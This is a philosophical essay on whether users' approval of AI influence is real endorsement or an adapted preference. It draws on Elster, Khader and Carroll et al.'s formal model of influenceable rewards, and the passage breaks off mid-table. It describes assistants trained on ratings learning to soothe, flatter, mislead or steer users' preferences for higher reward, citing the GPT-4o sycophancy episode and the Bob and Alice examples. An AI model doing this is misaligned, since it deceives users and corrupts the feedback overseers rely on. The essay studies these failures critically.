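# When Acceptance of AI Influence Is Genuine Endorsement and When It Is an Adapted Preference

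## Approval, preference and endorsement

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting, usually without noticing, to a limited set of options. The political theorist Jon Elster coined the term, and philosophers have mostly applied it to poverty and oppression, where people sometimes report being content with very little. A similar question arises when someone takes an AI system's advice for months, comes to believe or want something different, and is pleased with the result. Their approval may be their own judgement of the change, or it may be a product of the AI's influence, in which case it seems a poor justification for that influence. The difference matters to philosophers of autonomy and to the companies that train AI systems on what users approve of.

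Suppose a nurse consults an AI assistant for a year about whether to leave her job. She stays, and at the end of the year she gives the assistant the highest rating.

In version A, the assistant gave her reasons on both sides: the night shifts, the clinic across town that was hiring, and the pension she would lose by leaving before the spring. In version B, the developer had trained the assistant on user ratings, and it had learned that soothing her got higher ratings. Whenever she wrote after a bad shift, it told her how much her patients needed her and that things would look better in a month. In version C, the assistant never steered her, but her hospital made it the only way to get shifts and training. She resented this at first, but after some months she came to like the assistant.

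The rating is the same in all three versions. Anyone who sees only the rating cannot tell which nurse gave it.

### Belief, preference and value

An adviser can change the nurse's beliefs about her situation, for instance that the clinic across town is as short of staff as her own ward. An adviser can also change her preference for staying over leaving. Her values can change too, such as seeing patients through a long illness or being home when her children are, and these bear on many other choices. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, makes roughly the same distinction. It defines values as guiding principles that hold across situations, in contrast to shallow preferences that operate only in particular ones. On its account, an exchange with an AI assistant disempowers someone to the extent that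 it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less true to their own values, or their actions less in line with those values. A change in behaviour does not count by itself, so the paper sees no loss of empowerment when someone who gets GPS forgets how to navigate by the stars, even though they have lost a skill.

Preference is the least informative of these notions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a preference is formally just an ordering of two options, which can be read as a disposition to choose, a liking, or an all-things-considered judgement. The nurse could have any of these without the others. She might keep turning up for work even though she dislikes it and thinks, all things considered, that she should have left. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from values and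 reasons, so the bare ordering "stay over leave" omits what led her to it. In version A that might be the pension, and in version B it might be a belief that the bad months would pass, which she holds because the assistant kept assuring her they would. If that belief is false, her preference rests on a mistake even if her values are intact.

A rating is a further step removed from values. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, 2026) compared what people said they wanted from AI responses with what their ratings rewarded. Response length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, were at least as strongly associated with ratings as text-based measures of the qualities it had asked about. Even so, people who prioritised a quality favoured responses from models that others perceived as strong on it, and people who had asked for shorter answers gave length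 less weight. The nurse's top mark could therefore reflect both what she cares about in life and the response's use of bullet points.

### Acceptance, approval and endorsement

The nurse's response to the assistant also varies in strength. Acceptance is the weakest response, in which she goes along with the influence and does nothing to undo it. People accept many things they resent, as the nurse did in the first months of version C. Approval is any favourable response to an AI's influence, such as a good rating, a stated liking or continued use. Continued use is weak evidence of a favourable response, because in version C she had to use the assistant to work.

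"Endorsement" is best kept for approval that is the person's own judgement and so can count as a reason in favour of the influence. Suppose somebody doubts that an AI system should be advising nurses about their careers. If the nurse in version A endorses the advice, the doubter has to take her view into account. If her top mark in version B is only the result of a year of soothing, it is evidence that the soothing worked, and the doubter need not count it in favour of the advice.

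At least one AI company, Anthropic, has written this distinction into its standards. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes acceptable reliance as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Relying on a model for code is fine if the person does not want to learn to write it, but may not be if they have said they want to improve their skills. The document also separates a user's immediate desires from their final goals and long-term wellbeing. A thumbs-up does not establish that a user would endorse something on reflection. Establishing this is harder, and the document largely leaves it to what the model can reasonably infer.

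The question of whether later approval can justify an intervention predates chatbots. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that people benefit from how their lives go only if they endorse those lives, which seems a strong argument against improving people against their will. But people are sometimes glad later of what someone forced on them. Dworkin gave this later endorsement some weight, within limits that *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009) criticises as arbitrary. Dworkin may have set the wrong limits, but some limit seems necessary, because otherwise any intervention thorough enough to make people grateful for it would be justified.

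### Autonomy and authenticity

Philosophers of autonomy study what makes a judgement a person's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) defines individual autonomy as the capacity to be one's own person, living by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that are not the product of manipulation or other distorting forces. Most accounts combine competency conditions, which concern abilities such as rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception, with authenticity conditions, which concern the person's motives. A desire is authentic if it is in some sense the person's own, and many philosophers take this to require that she can reflect on the desire and identify with it.

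Autonomy in this sense differs from freedom, which is the ability to act on what one wants. The nurse in version C has lost some freedom, since she cannot get shifts any other way. Whether she has also lost autonomy depends on how the restriction affected her wants. If she had kept grumbling about the assistant while using it, her motives would have stayed her own, but she came to like it, which raises doubt about whether they are.

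A person can also lack autonomy in just one area of life. An addicted smoker may run the rest of her life well but be helpless about cigarettes. So one can doubt the nurse's rating without treating her as unfit to run her own affairs.

### How ratings become a training signal

The nurse's rating may also shape what the assistant does next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a method in which developers start with a language model already trained on a large body of text. They show people alternative responses to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. Many developers also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks from ordinary users. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and then adjust the language model to produce responses the reward model scores highly. Lambert calls the human data a proxy signal because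 nobody can write down what people value as a formula. Developers now also train on feedback from AI systems, on data they generate from written specifications, and on tasks where software can check the answer. Outsiders do not know the balance of human and AI feedback in the latest models.

Getting from a choice to a value requires a model of how people choose. The most common one, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set it out, is

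P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person picks option c, E[U(c)] is the expected utility of that option for them, and β measures how reliably they pick the option with the highest expected utility. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. Training uses the formula to infer the utilities that would explain people's choices. The formula does not represent how U came about, so the nurse's rating moves the estimate by the same amount in versions A, B and C. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* warns that methods which assume fixed preferences may reward AI systems for influencing people in ways those people do not truly want.

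Systems similar to version B have been built in practice. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot partly on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, but that was enough to train a reward model. In a live test, the model that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the baseline, and the researchers found its tone more positive and bubbly, but its helpfulness scores fell. When they pushed the optimisation too far, the chatbot began saying "Bye! Sending Love!" at the end of conversations.

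The better-known case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI launched it. The company began withdrawing the update within days and described the launch as "the wrong call". OpenAI thinks several changes together caused the problem, so the ratings were probably one of several causes.

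*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tests the idea that people simply reward flattery against three datasets of human comparisons and finds much less support for it than the usual account implies. Whether raters preferred a validating response depended on the content of the user's claim and on whether it was valid, and the preference was common where agreement was appropriate, so one should not conclude that raters were simply rewarding flattery. The paper leaves open the possibility that a model could still learn to agree too readily. If most of the claims in a dataset are valid, raters will reward agreement for good reasons, but the model may learn only that agreement is rewarded.

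Feedback from ordinary use is less reassuring. Sharma and colleagues looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for Claude and found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Among the rarer conversations that showed signs of actual distortion, ratings were also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the AI had drafted. Users who had acted this way often expressed regret. This pattern is what one would expect if approval falls only when people notice that something has gone wrong. A real weakness of the comparison is that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

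### Every preference has outside causes

Even if the assistant caused the nurse's wish to stay, the wish may still be her own and her approval may still have value, because every preference has causes outside the person who holds it. She may have gone into nursing because an aunt did, and she may like her ward because of the colleagues she happened to get. John Stuart Mill, a strong defender of individuality, counted desires as a person's own when they expressed a nature "developed and modified by his own culture".

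The same holds when the cause is an AI system. Suppose the pension decided the matter for the nurse in version A, and she would never have thought about it if the assistant had not raised it. Her preference for staying is then an AI-produced preference, meaning one caused by an AI system's own influence, whether or not anyone intended it. There need not be anything wrong with that, since people are supposed to change their minds when they hear a good reason. In version C, the liking that looks suspect came from the hospital's rule, and the assistant did no steering. So being caused by the AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for a preference to be inauthentic.

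Harry Frankfurt, whose work in the 1970s helped start the modern debate, came close to the opposite extreme, that causes never matter. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* presents his view, a desire is a person's own if she has a higher-order desire that it should move her to act, regardless of where either desire came from. The standard objection is that a hypnotist could implant both desires. The victim would identify with what she wants, but hardly anyone would call her autonomous. John Christman responded by making the way a person came to have a desire part of what determines whether it is hers.

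Some causes of a preference must therefore disqualify it, but not all. The test for separating them also can't be too strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any plausible account of basic autonomy has to count most adults as autonomous. If nearly every human preference failed the test, we couldn't use it to learn anything specific about AI.

The literature on autonomy and adaptive preferences suggests three tests. A preference has procedural independence if it formed without influences that subvert the person's own reflection. It passes the test of counterfactual reflection if she would still accept it after considering how she came to have it. It meets the capability conditions if she has the real options, understanding and skills she needs to refuse or revise what she accepts.

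## What makes a preference adaptive

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox cannot reach a bunch of grapes, so he decides they are sour and walks away. Elster's *Sour grapes*, a 1982 essay that became a chapter of his 1983 book of the same name, uses the fox to criticise utilitarianism, which judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. If someone keeps the fox away from the grapes, a utilitarian has to say the fox loses nothing, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't reach them. His low opinion of the grapes is therefore a poor reason for keeping them from him, much as the nurse's top mark in version B is a poor reason for the soothing that produced it.

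Elster called this process adaptive preference formation. Wanting many things one cannot have is hard to live with, and people can escape the strain by ceasing to want them. On Elster's account, a drive to reduce frustration causes this change without their deciding on it or being aware of it.

Adaptation changes how people value their options. In La Fontaine's version of the fable, the fox wrongly believes the grapes are too green. Elster wanted to distinguish such mistakes from adaptation, though he admitted that the two can be hard to tell apart. Someone who misses a promotion has misread the situation if he concludes that his superiors fear his ability, but he has adapted if he concludes that the top job was never worth having.

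People who adapt their preferences also tend to cut back their wants further than their circumstances require, usually by coming to think less of what they can't have.

### Character planning, learning and manipulation

Elster did not object to people deliberately fitting their wants to their circumstances, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommend. The man who missed the promotion might notice that he is frustrated, understand why, and set about enjoying the leisure that a less prestigious job allows. Elster called this character planning. The man is knowingly acting on a higher-order desire.

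He may look exactly like someone who has adapted. Elster thought that one can generally tell the two apart only by finding out how the want came about. The philosopher Luc Bovens argued in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) that the results differ, because planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. The fox presumably still likes ripe fruit, so his verdict on these grapes no longer fits the rest of his tastes.

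Learning is harder to separate from adaptation. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that farm labourers who are reluctant to move to the city may not stay reluctant after moving, and that employment policy should take this into account. Elster replied that it depends on why they change their minds. Labourers who have learned what city life is like have better-informed preferences than before. But they may merely have got used to the city, and would get used to the countryside again if someone sent them back. If preferences adjust in this way to wherever people live, Elster thought, a planner who relied on the preferences people have after moving would have no need to consult anyone's preferences at all.

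His rule of thumb is that a preference changed by adaptation reverses when the old situation returns, while one changed by learning persists. He called irreversibility neither a necessary nor a sufficient sign of learning. Addiction can be irreversible too, and people sometimes lose what they have learned.

Sometimes the preference comes first and the restriction follows. Elster mentions people who marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. If the nurse asked her assistant to hide job adverts because she wanted to stay, she would be doing something similar, and the match between her wants and her options would be no cause for suspicion. But Elster warned that a preference that led someone to restrict their options can come to depend on the restriction, so that it would have changed if they had left the options open.

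For AI, the most important contrast is between adaptation and manipulation. The political theorist Steven Lukes had suggested that the supreme exercise of power is to get other people to have the desires you want them to have. Following the historian Paul Veyne, Elster doubted that rulers can usually do this on purpose. Subjects who come to glorify their rulers make the rulers' lives easier, but they do it because constant frustration would be unbearable, not because the rulers benefit. So adaptation starts inside the person who adapts, even when somebody else closed off the options and profits from the result, while manipulation starts with someone else. Elster thought manipulation could be condemned out of hand on grounds of autonomy, but he needed an essay to explain what was troubling about adaptation.

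### Freedom to do otherwise

Elster admitted that he could not define an autonomous want, but he thought he could rule out adaptation in particular cases. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it or not, and knows this, then necessity cannot have shaped the want. In the fable, the fox calls the grapes sour when he cannot reach them. We would be more inclined to believe him if he could.

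Whether a preference is adaptive depends on what the person believes about her options. A nurse who wrongly believes that no other hospital would hire her can adapt her preferences to that belief just as she would to a real lack of jobs.

Passing this test rules out adaptation, but Elster said that other disreputable mechanisms might still have shaped the want. Failing it does not establish adaptation, because people sometimes love what they could not have escaped. For these cases he suggested indirect evidence. Someone who wants many things she can't have evidently does not adjust all her wants to her circumstances, which is some reason to trust her about the thing she can't avoid. If the nurse in version C still complains about the canteen and the parking, her liking for the assistant becomes a little more credible.

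Elster also proposed, quite tentatively, a condition on the preferences themselves. Suppose a person's options change from one set to another. Write x P₁ y if she strictly prefers x to y while she has the first set, and x P₂ y if she does so while she has the second. Her preferences meet the condition if there is no pair of options, available or not, for which

x P₁ y and y P₂ x

A strict preference may become indifference, and indifference may become a strict preference, but a strict preference may not reverse. When the fox gives up on grapes, he should not also switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries. In one of Elster's examples, a free civilian would rather be a civilian than a concentration camp prisoner, and rather a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, he ranks being a guard first, a civilian second and a prisoner last. If he had instead become indifferent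 between being a civilian and being a prisoner, and still preferred both to being a guard, Elster would have credited him with truly Stoic self-mastery.

A weakness of this test is that learning can also reverse a preference, so it works best on options about which the person has learned nothing new. Elster's labourer, who reverses his ranking of different kinds of farming after moving to the city, is a good example because he no longer does any of them and has presumably learned little about farming there.

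### Contentment as a measure of welfare

Elster's broader aim was to reject the idea that satisfaction measures how well people are doing. He imagined that people before the Industrial Revolution wanted little and had it, while people afterwards had more but were more frustrated because they wanted more still, yet would not have gone back. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must still say that the earlier state was better. Elster found this unacceptable because the same reasoning would recommend solving social problems with tranquillisers. People who stop adapting their wants to their circumstances may become less happy and more autonomous, and he thought the gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh the loss of happiness.

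Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and the position of women. Sen argued that satisfaction is a bad guide to how deprived people are faring, because people who have never had much often adjust their desires to what they can expect. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes women she met in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India. They were severely malnourished, and their village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

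The women were happy with the changes and would not have chosen to go back. But their discontent had gone up, so anyone who measured the programme by satisfaction might have concluded that it had done harm. Nussbaum uses the case against what she calls subjective welfarism, the view that all existing preferences count equally and that social choice should aggregate them. She also rejects the opposite extreme, that people's desires are irrelevant to what is good for them, because it leaves out what the women themselves came to think.

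The programme was itself an outside influence on what the women wanted, and Nussbaum reports that critics of feminism call this sort of thing brainwashing. The women's later approval can't answer that charge by itself, for the same reason that a person's gratitude for a forced improvement can't. But Nussbaum begins from an independent account of what people need to live well, and the women's approval agrees with it. It also helps that the women could check for flies on food and dirty water themselves.

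Nussbaum's women also differ from Elster's fox in that they had known no other way of living, whereas he had wanted the grapes before he stopped. The encyclopedia entry *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* notes that Sen and Nussbaum describe adaptive preferences as the product of lifelong habituation, while Elster describes a process by which someone turns away from a desire in order to escape discomfort. Elster's condition about flipped preferences can't be applied to lifelong habituation, because there is no earlier preference to compare with the present one. The same will hold for people who have used AI advisers since childhood.

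A person can also stay silent without having an adapted preference. Nussbaum also writes about Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay. Jayamma saw no prospect of change, so she did not protest. She might have taken equal pay as soon as it was offered. If so, she had accepted the low wage without coming to prefer it.

### Khader's definition

The philosopher Serene Khader proposed a narrower definition in 2011. She counts a preference as adaptive in the worrying sense if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions bad for basic flourishing, and they would probably change it after scrutinising it and living in better conditions.

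The clause about flourishing excludes the many adaptations that do no serious harm. A teenager who fails a few auditions and stops wanting to be a concert pianist has adapted to her options, but she can still flourish without the piano. Applying the clause requires an account of what flourishing consists of. Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, had already concluded that one cannot identify adaptive preferences without a theory of the good. Elster tried to identify them by their causes, which Khader considers insufficient.

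Khader counts a preference as adaptive only if it formed under bad conditions, which distinguishes between people whose preferences look alike. A monk who fasts and a villager who has never had enough to eat may be equally thin and content, but only the monk had the option of eating more.

The requirement that the preference would probably change if the person had better options gives them some say in whether it counts as adaptive. Khader warns in *Adaptive preferences* that outsiders may mistake an unfamiliar idea of the good life, or a sensible response to bad conditions, for adaptation. A mother who eats less so that her working son can eat more may be making the best trade-off available to her. Khader suggests assuming that people generally desire their own flourishing. If someone has good alternatives, thinks hard about them and still keeps the preference, that counts against calling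 it adaptive.

The women of Andhra Pradesh seem to meet the whole definition, but we know this only because they changed their minds after the programme came. Before then, an observer would have had to predict that change. The kind of scrutiny also matters. Forceful enough persuasion can change almost any preference, including a healthy one, so a change proves little if the person helping someone scrutinise her preference was pushing her to change it.

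Khader holds that adaptive preferences are compatible with both autonomy and agency, according to *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. Under her definition, an adaptive preference is a reason to improve conditions and discuss the preference further, but it does not justify ignoring the person who has it.

### Is adaptation itself a fault?

Elster treated autonomy as whatever remains after removing the wants shaped by suspect processes. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) points out that this is circular, since we need some idea of autonomy to know which processes are suspect. The problem with adaptation also can't be that it is unconscious, because hunger and sleepiness arise without conscious planning and nobody thinks they threaten autonomy.

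Colburn locates the fault in covert influence, meaning influence that explains a person's preference only as long as it stays hidden from them. He borrows an example in which a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. People in the audience find that they want ice cream and suppose this has something to do with how nice it is. If they learn about the adverts, some may disown the desire and others may find independent reasons for keeping it, but either way the adverts alone no longer explain what they want. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he knows that he believes it only because they are out of reach. Character planning is different because the planner knows the explanation all along.

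The philosopher Donald Bruckner (2011) argues in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. He suspects Colburn of confusing what caused a preference with what justifies it, and he points out that what explains how a preference began may not explain why someone keeps it.

Bruckner seems to be right that there is nothing much wrong with the customer wanting ice cream if she still wants it after learning of the adverts. Before she learned of them, though, her desire was not a judgment about ice cream, and the cinema could not honestly have cited its sales as proof that the audience had judged the ice cream to be good. Colburn's argument is strongest as an objection to using preferences as proof of such judgments.

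Bruckner sorts good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection. A runner who ruins her knee might take up swimming because it is all she can manage, and after a year prefer it. Her options shaped her preference, and she may not have noticed it happening. If she thinks it over and is glad to be a swimmer, it is hard to see what is irrational about her preference. In his reply to Colburn, Bruckner adds that she should reflect on how she came to have the preference as well as on what she prefers.

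People can also adapt the standards they use to reflect on their preferences. Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who would rather not wash the dishes but has a strong higher-order desire to be free of such disobedient wishes. On reflection she sides with obedience, but she may value it only because her society offers independent-minded women so little. Colburn uses this example against theories that define autonomy as higher-order endorsement, but it also applies to Bruckner's account. Bruckner's added requirement that she consider where her love of obedience came from helps somewhat, but she would still be judging it by the values her upbringing gave her.

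Another reply, from *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, is that some people who adapt make a mistake in their reasoning: they change the meaning of the reasons behind their new preference. Someone who always wanted a good job, meaning interesting work, might fail to get one and start using "good" to mean close to home, without noticing the change. The runner need not have made this mistake, so the criticism applies to only some adaptive preferences.

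The philosopher Dale Dorsey rejected the whole approach in 2017. He took no stand on whether the usual examples are problematic, but argued that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. His argument has considerable force, since nearly everyone's wants respond to what is available, and most of the results are harmless. The women in Andhra Pradesh were badly off because they lacked food and clean water, which would have been just as bad for them if their contentment had had some other cause.

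The best reply is that adaptation changes what a preference is evidence for.

If a villager would be content with whatever water she had, her contentment is not evidence of the water's quality. Dorsey could accept this point, because it doesn't imply that her contentment is bad for her. It implies only that the authorities can't cite her contentment to defend the water supply.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes (2009) describes a growing number of disabled people who say they are fine and enjoy their experience of disability. Other people often explain away such reports as adaptation. Barnes objects that this silences the people who know most about disability. The main reason for doubting their reports is the assumption that disability is bad, which is the very claim they dispute. Non-disabled people also adjust to the bodies they have, yet people don't discount what they say about their lives.

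Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, distinguishes adaptive preferences that are an unreliable guide to the person's own interests from those that are an unreliable guide to just policy. Only the first kind is irrational. Suppose a wheelchair user says that she has a good life and doesn't mind missing the town library, which has steps at the door. She may be entirely right about her life, but the council still shouldn't treat what she says as a reason to leave the steps there. Begon's distinction answers much of Barnes's worry, but Begon regards both kinds of preference as nonautonomous, and some people who hold them would surely resent that description.

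### Adapted to options or produced by an influencer

Elster's distinctions fit the nurse fairly well, though he was writing about rulers and farm labourers. In version C, if the lack of alternatives made her like the assistant, her preference is adaptive in the strict sense.

In version B nobody restricted her options, and we will assume she knew she was free to stay or leave. Her wish to stay therefore passes Elster's test of freedom to do otherwise, even though a year of soothing produced it. Elster meant the test to detect only adaptation, so this result is not a failure of the test. But an auditor who borrowed the idea of adaptive preferences and checked whether users had alternatives would find nothing wrong with version B.

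It is less clear whether version B is manipulation in Elster's sense, because he had deliberate manipulation in mind, and the developer wanted good ratings and may not have cared where she worked. But the higher ratings do explain the soothing, whereas the benefit rulers get from being glorified by their subjects does not explain the glorifying. The influence also came from outside her, which on Elster's account separates manipulation from adaptation. Whether an unintended influence counts as manipulation depends on one's theory of manipulation. For now, "something near it" is accurate enough, and her wish to stay is in any case an AI-produced preference.

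Colburn's account covers both versions. In version B, the nurse could hardly keep believing that next month will be better if she knew she believed it only because such assurances had earned high ratings. In version C, she could hardly keep thinking the assistant excellent if she knew she thought so only because she had no other way to get shifts. Covertness is thus a plausible account of what the two versions have in common, but it doesn't help anyone find the cause or decide what to change.

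For version B, the evidence is what the assistant wrote and what the nurse would have wanted if it had written something else. An investigator could read the conversations, or give similar nurses assistants that answer differently while keeping their jobs and alternatives the same. If the nurses' wishes to stay or leave change with the assistant's answers, its influence matters. In version C, the conversations would show that the assistant did nothing wrong, so the investigator should keep the assistant the same and change the rule, for instance by letting some wards book shifts by phone. Nurses who still use and like the assistant have probably learned that it is good, though they may also continue out of habit. If their liking fades once they can use the phone, it was probably an adapted preference.

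Elster's condition on flipped preferences suggests another check. Suppose that before the rule, the nurse would rather phone the ward manager than fill in a paper rota, and that neither option is now available. If she now says she would prefer the paper rota, her experience with the assistant can't easily explain the change.

The remedies differ in the same way. In version B, the assistant or its training has to change, because a phone line for booking shifts would not stop the soothing. In version C, the hospital has to restore the alternatives, which retraining the assistant would not do. Telling the nurse what has happened might be enough to make her reconsider in version B. In version C, she would know that she had adapted but still have no other way to get shifts. Her ratings might fall after either remedy, as contentment did in Andhra Pradesh, but that would not show that the remedy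 had failed.

By Khader's definition, version C probably doesn't involve a worrying adaptive preference, because liking a piece of scheduling software is hardly at odds with basic flourishing. The hospital still shouldn't cite the nurse's rating as proof that its rule is good. That is a doubt about the rule, of the kind Begon describes, and it is no reason to think that the nurse is irrational or to overrule her about what she likes. Barnes's objection also applies to AI companions. People who say they are happy with one may have adapted to loneliness, but one can't establish this just by assuming that such companionship is bad for them.

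The two processes can also work together. Suppose the assistant falsely tells the nurse that the clinic across town has stopped hiring. She gives up on the clinic, and after a few weeks she decides that she would never have liked it there. The assistant gave her the false belief, and she then adapted her preference to it. She was free to leave, and the assistant never urged her to stay, so an investigator who looked only at the local job market or only for such messages would miss the cause. To find it, the investigator would have to compare what the assistant told her about her options with the options she really had.

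## How a system rewarded for approval can come to produce it

In version B, rewarding the assistant for high ratings changed what the nurse wanted, though nobody intended to keep her in her job. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll, Davis Foote, Anand Siththaranjan, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, 2024) gives a mathematical model of how this can happen.

Their opening example resembles hers. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that calming her worries about health achieves this better than urging her to eat well. So it calms her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. Alice later approves of what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her at the start.

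### A person whose standards can change

Researchers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, in which the system takes actions, the world responds, and one fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. Their version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- S is the set of states the outside world can be in.
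- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how they evaluate events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI system.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the world and the person move to a given pair of states at step t + 1, given where they were at step t and what the system did.
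- R(s, a, s′; θ) is the score that the person would give, when in cognitive state θ, to a step in which the system takes action a and the world moves from s to s′.

The θ in the last item means the same event can have two scores. The nurse might have given a soothing reply two out of five before her year of soothing and five out of five afterwards.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon H is the number of steps over which the system adds up scores. By the standard of a given θ, the best policy is the one that maximises

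E[R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ) + … ]

over H steps, where E stands for the expected value. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the standard of every cognitive state the person could reach. Alice's situation is presumably like this, since her earlier and later selves want different things from the assistant.

To define influence, the model compares the system with one that always does nothing, whose policy is π_noop. A policy π influences the person if

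P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

An AI influences a person if the person's cognitive states are likely to develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. The definition covers side effects as well as intended changes, and good influence as well as bad, so telling the nurse about her pension counts.

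What counts as doing nothing is not always clear. A news recommender has to show something, so in one example Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary. In version C, a silent assistant is the wrong comparison, because it would leave the hospital's rule in place and the nurse without shifts.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his original state. The original Bob scores inaction at 10 and conspiracy content at −100, while the converted Bob scores inaction at −100 and conspiracy content at 100. The original Bob wants the system never to show him the content, even if he has already been converted, and the converted Bob wants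 it always to show him the content, even if he is back in his original state.

Suppose the system maximises the total of Bob's scores, each given by the standard he holds at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and they argue that it is roughly what recommender systems maximise when developers use reinforcement learning to increase clicks over time. The original Bob gives the first piece of conspiracy content a score of −100, and the converted Bob gives each later piece 100. Steering him for H steps therefore gives a total of −100 + 100(H − 1), compared with 10H for leaving him alone.

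| Steps | Leave Bob alone | Steer Bob at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Steering Bob gives a higher total reward than not steering him from the third step on. The original Bob's objection counts only once in that total, because his preferences have changed by the next step and he no longer objects.

If the system optimizes for Bob's final preferences instead, steering him is immediately optimal. One piece of conspiracy content converts him, and the converted Bob looks back and rates it 100. If the system had left him alone, he would have looked back and given a rating of 10. The penalty at the first step disappears because the system no longer counts the original Bob's preferences. The nurse's rating at the end of the year also reflects final preferences.

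Training a language model on human ratings is similar, in that raters judge a response after it has had a chance to influence them. Carroll and colleagues concede that this stretches the idea of a preference change. The comparison also depends on what counts as a step. If a step is one word or part of a word, the rater judges a long sequence of steps at the end, but if it is a whole reply, the system optimizes only one step ahead.

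A defender of real-time reward could argue that the system has done Bob a favour if his converted life really is worth 100 a step to him, but only by assuming that 100 points from the converted Bob are worth the same as 100 from the original. The original Bob might protest that his −100 was far too small a penalty, and that it should grow with the number of steps he would spend as a conspiracy theorist. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and there is no obvious limit to how far the two could go.

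Another example in the paper is harder to defend. A person originally scores inaction 5 and influence 0. Once influenced, she scores inaction 25 and influence 20. She prefers to be left alone in both states, yet a system that maximises real-time reward influences her at every step except the last, because her scores are much higher in the altered state. So if the nurse had merely started giving higher scores, such a system could earn more reward by keeping her that way.

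### The reluctant poet

The obvious fix, scoring everything by the person's initial preferences, protects the original Bob. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first meets him, it will keep him one and convert him again if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In another of their examples, the developers of a therapy chatbot learned what Charlie wanted when he approved of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, so the chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again every few months may not help, because a person whose preferences are locked in will repeat them.

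A system that ignores all later preferences can still have a reason to change them, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it and rate that life −10 at every step.

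If the assistant goes by the man's initial preferences, it should push him into poetry and keep him there. But living as a poet would make him stop wanting that life, and the preferences he had by then would not count.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, by the standard they have then | Makes it worthwhile to turn people into higher scorers; steers Bob if there are at least three steps |
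| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections; steers Bob at once |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in what they first wanted, and can still change them, as with the poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step without the AI | Gives up on helping people to improve on that, and still pushes the poet into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the AI leaves the development of their standards unchanged | Excludes good influence along with bad, and often permits only inaction |
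| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Still serves clickbait, keeps a converted Bob converted, and limits what the system can do |
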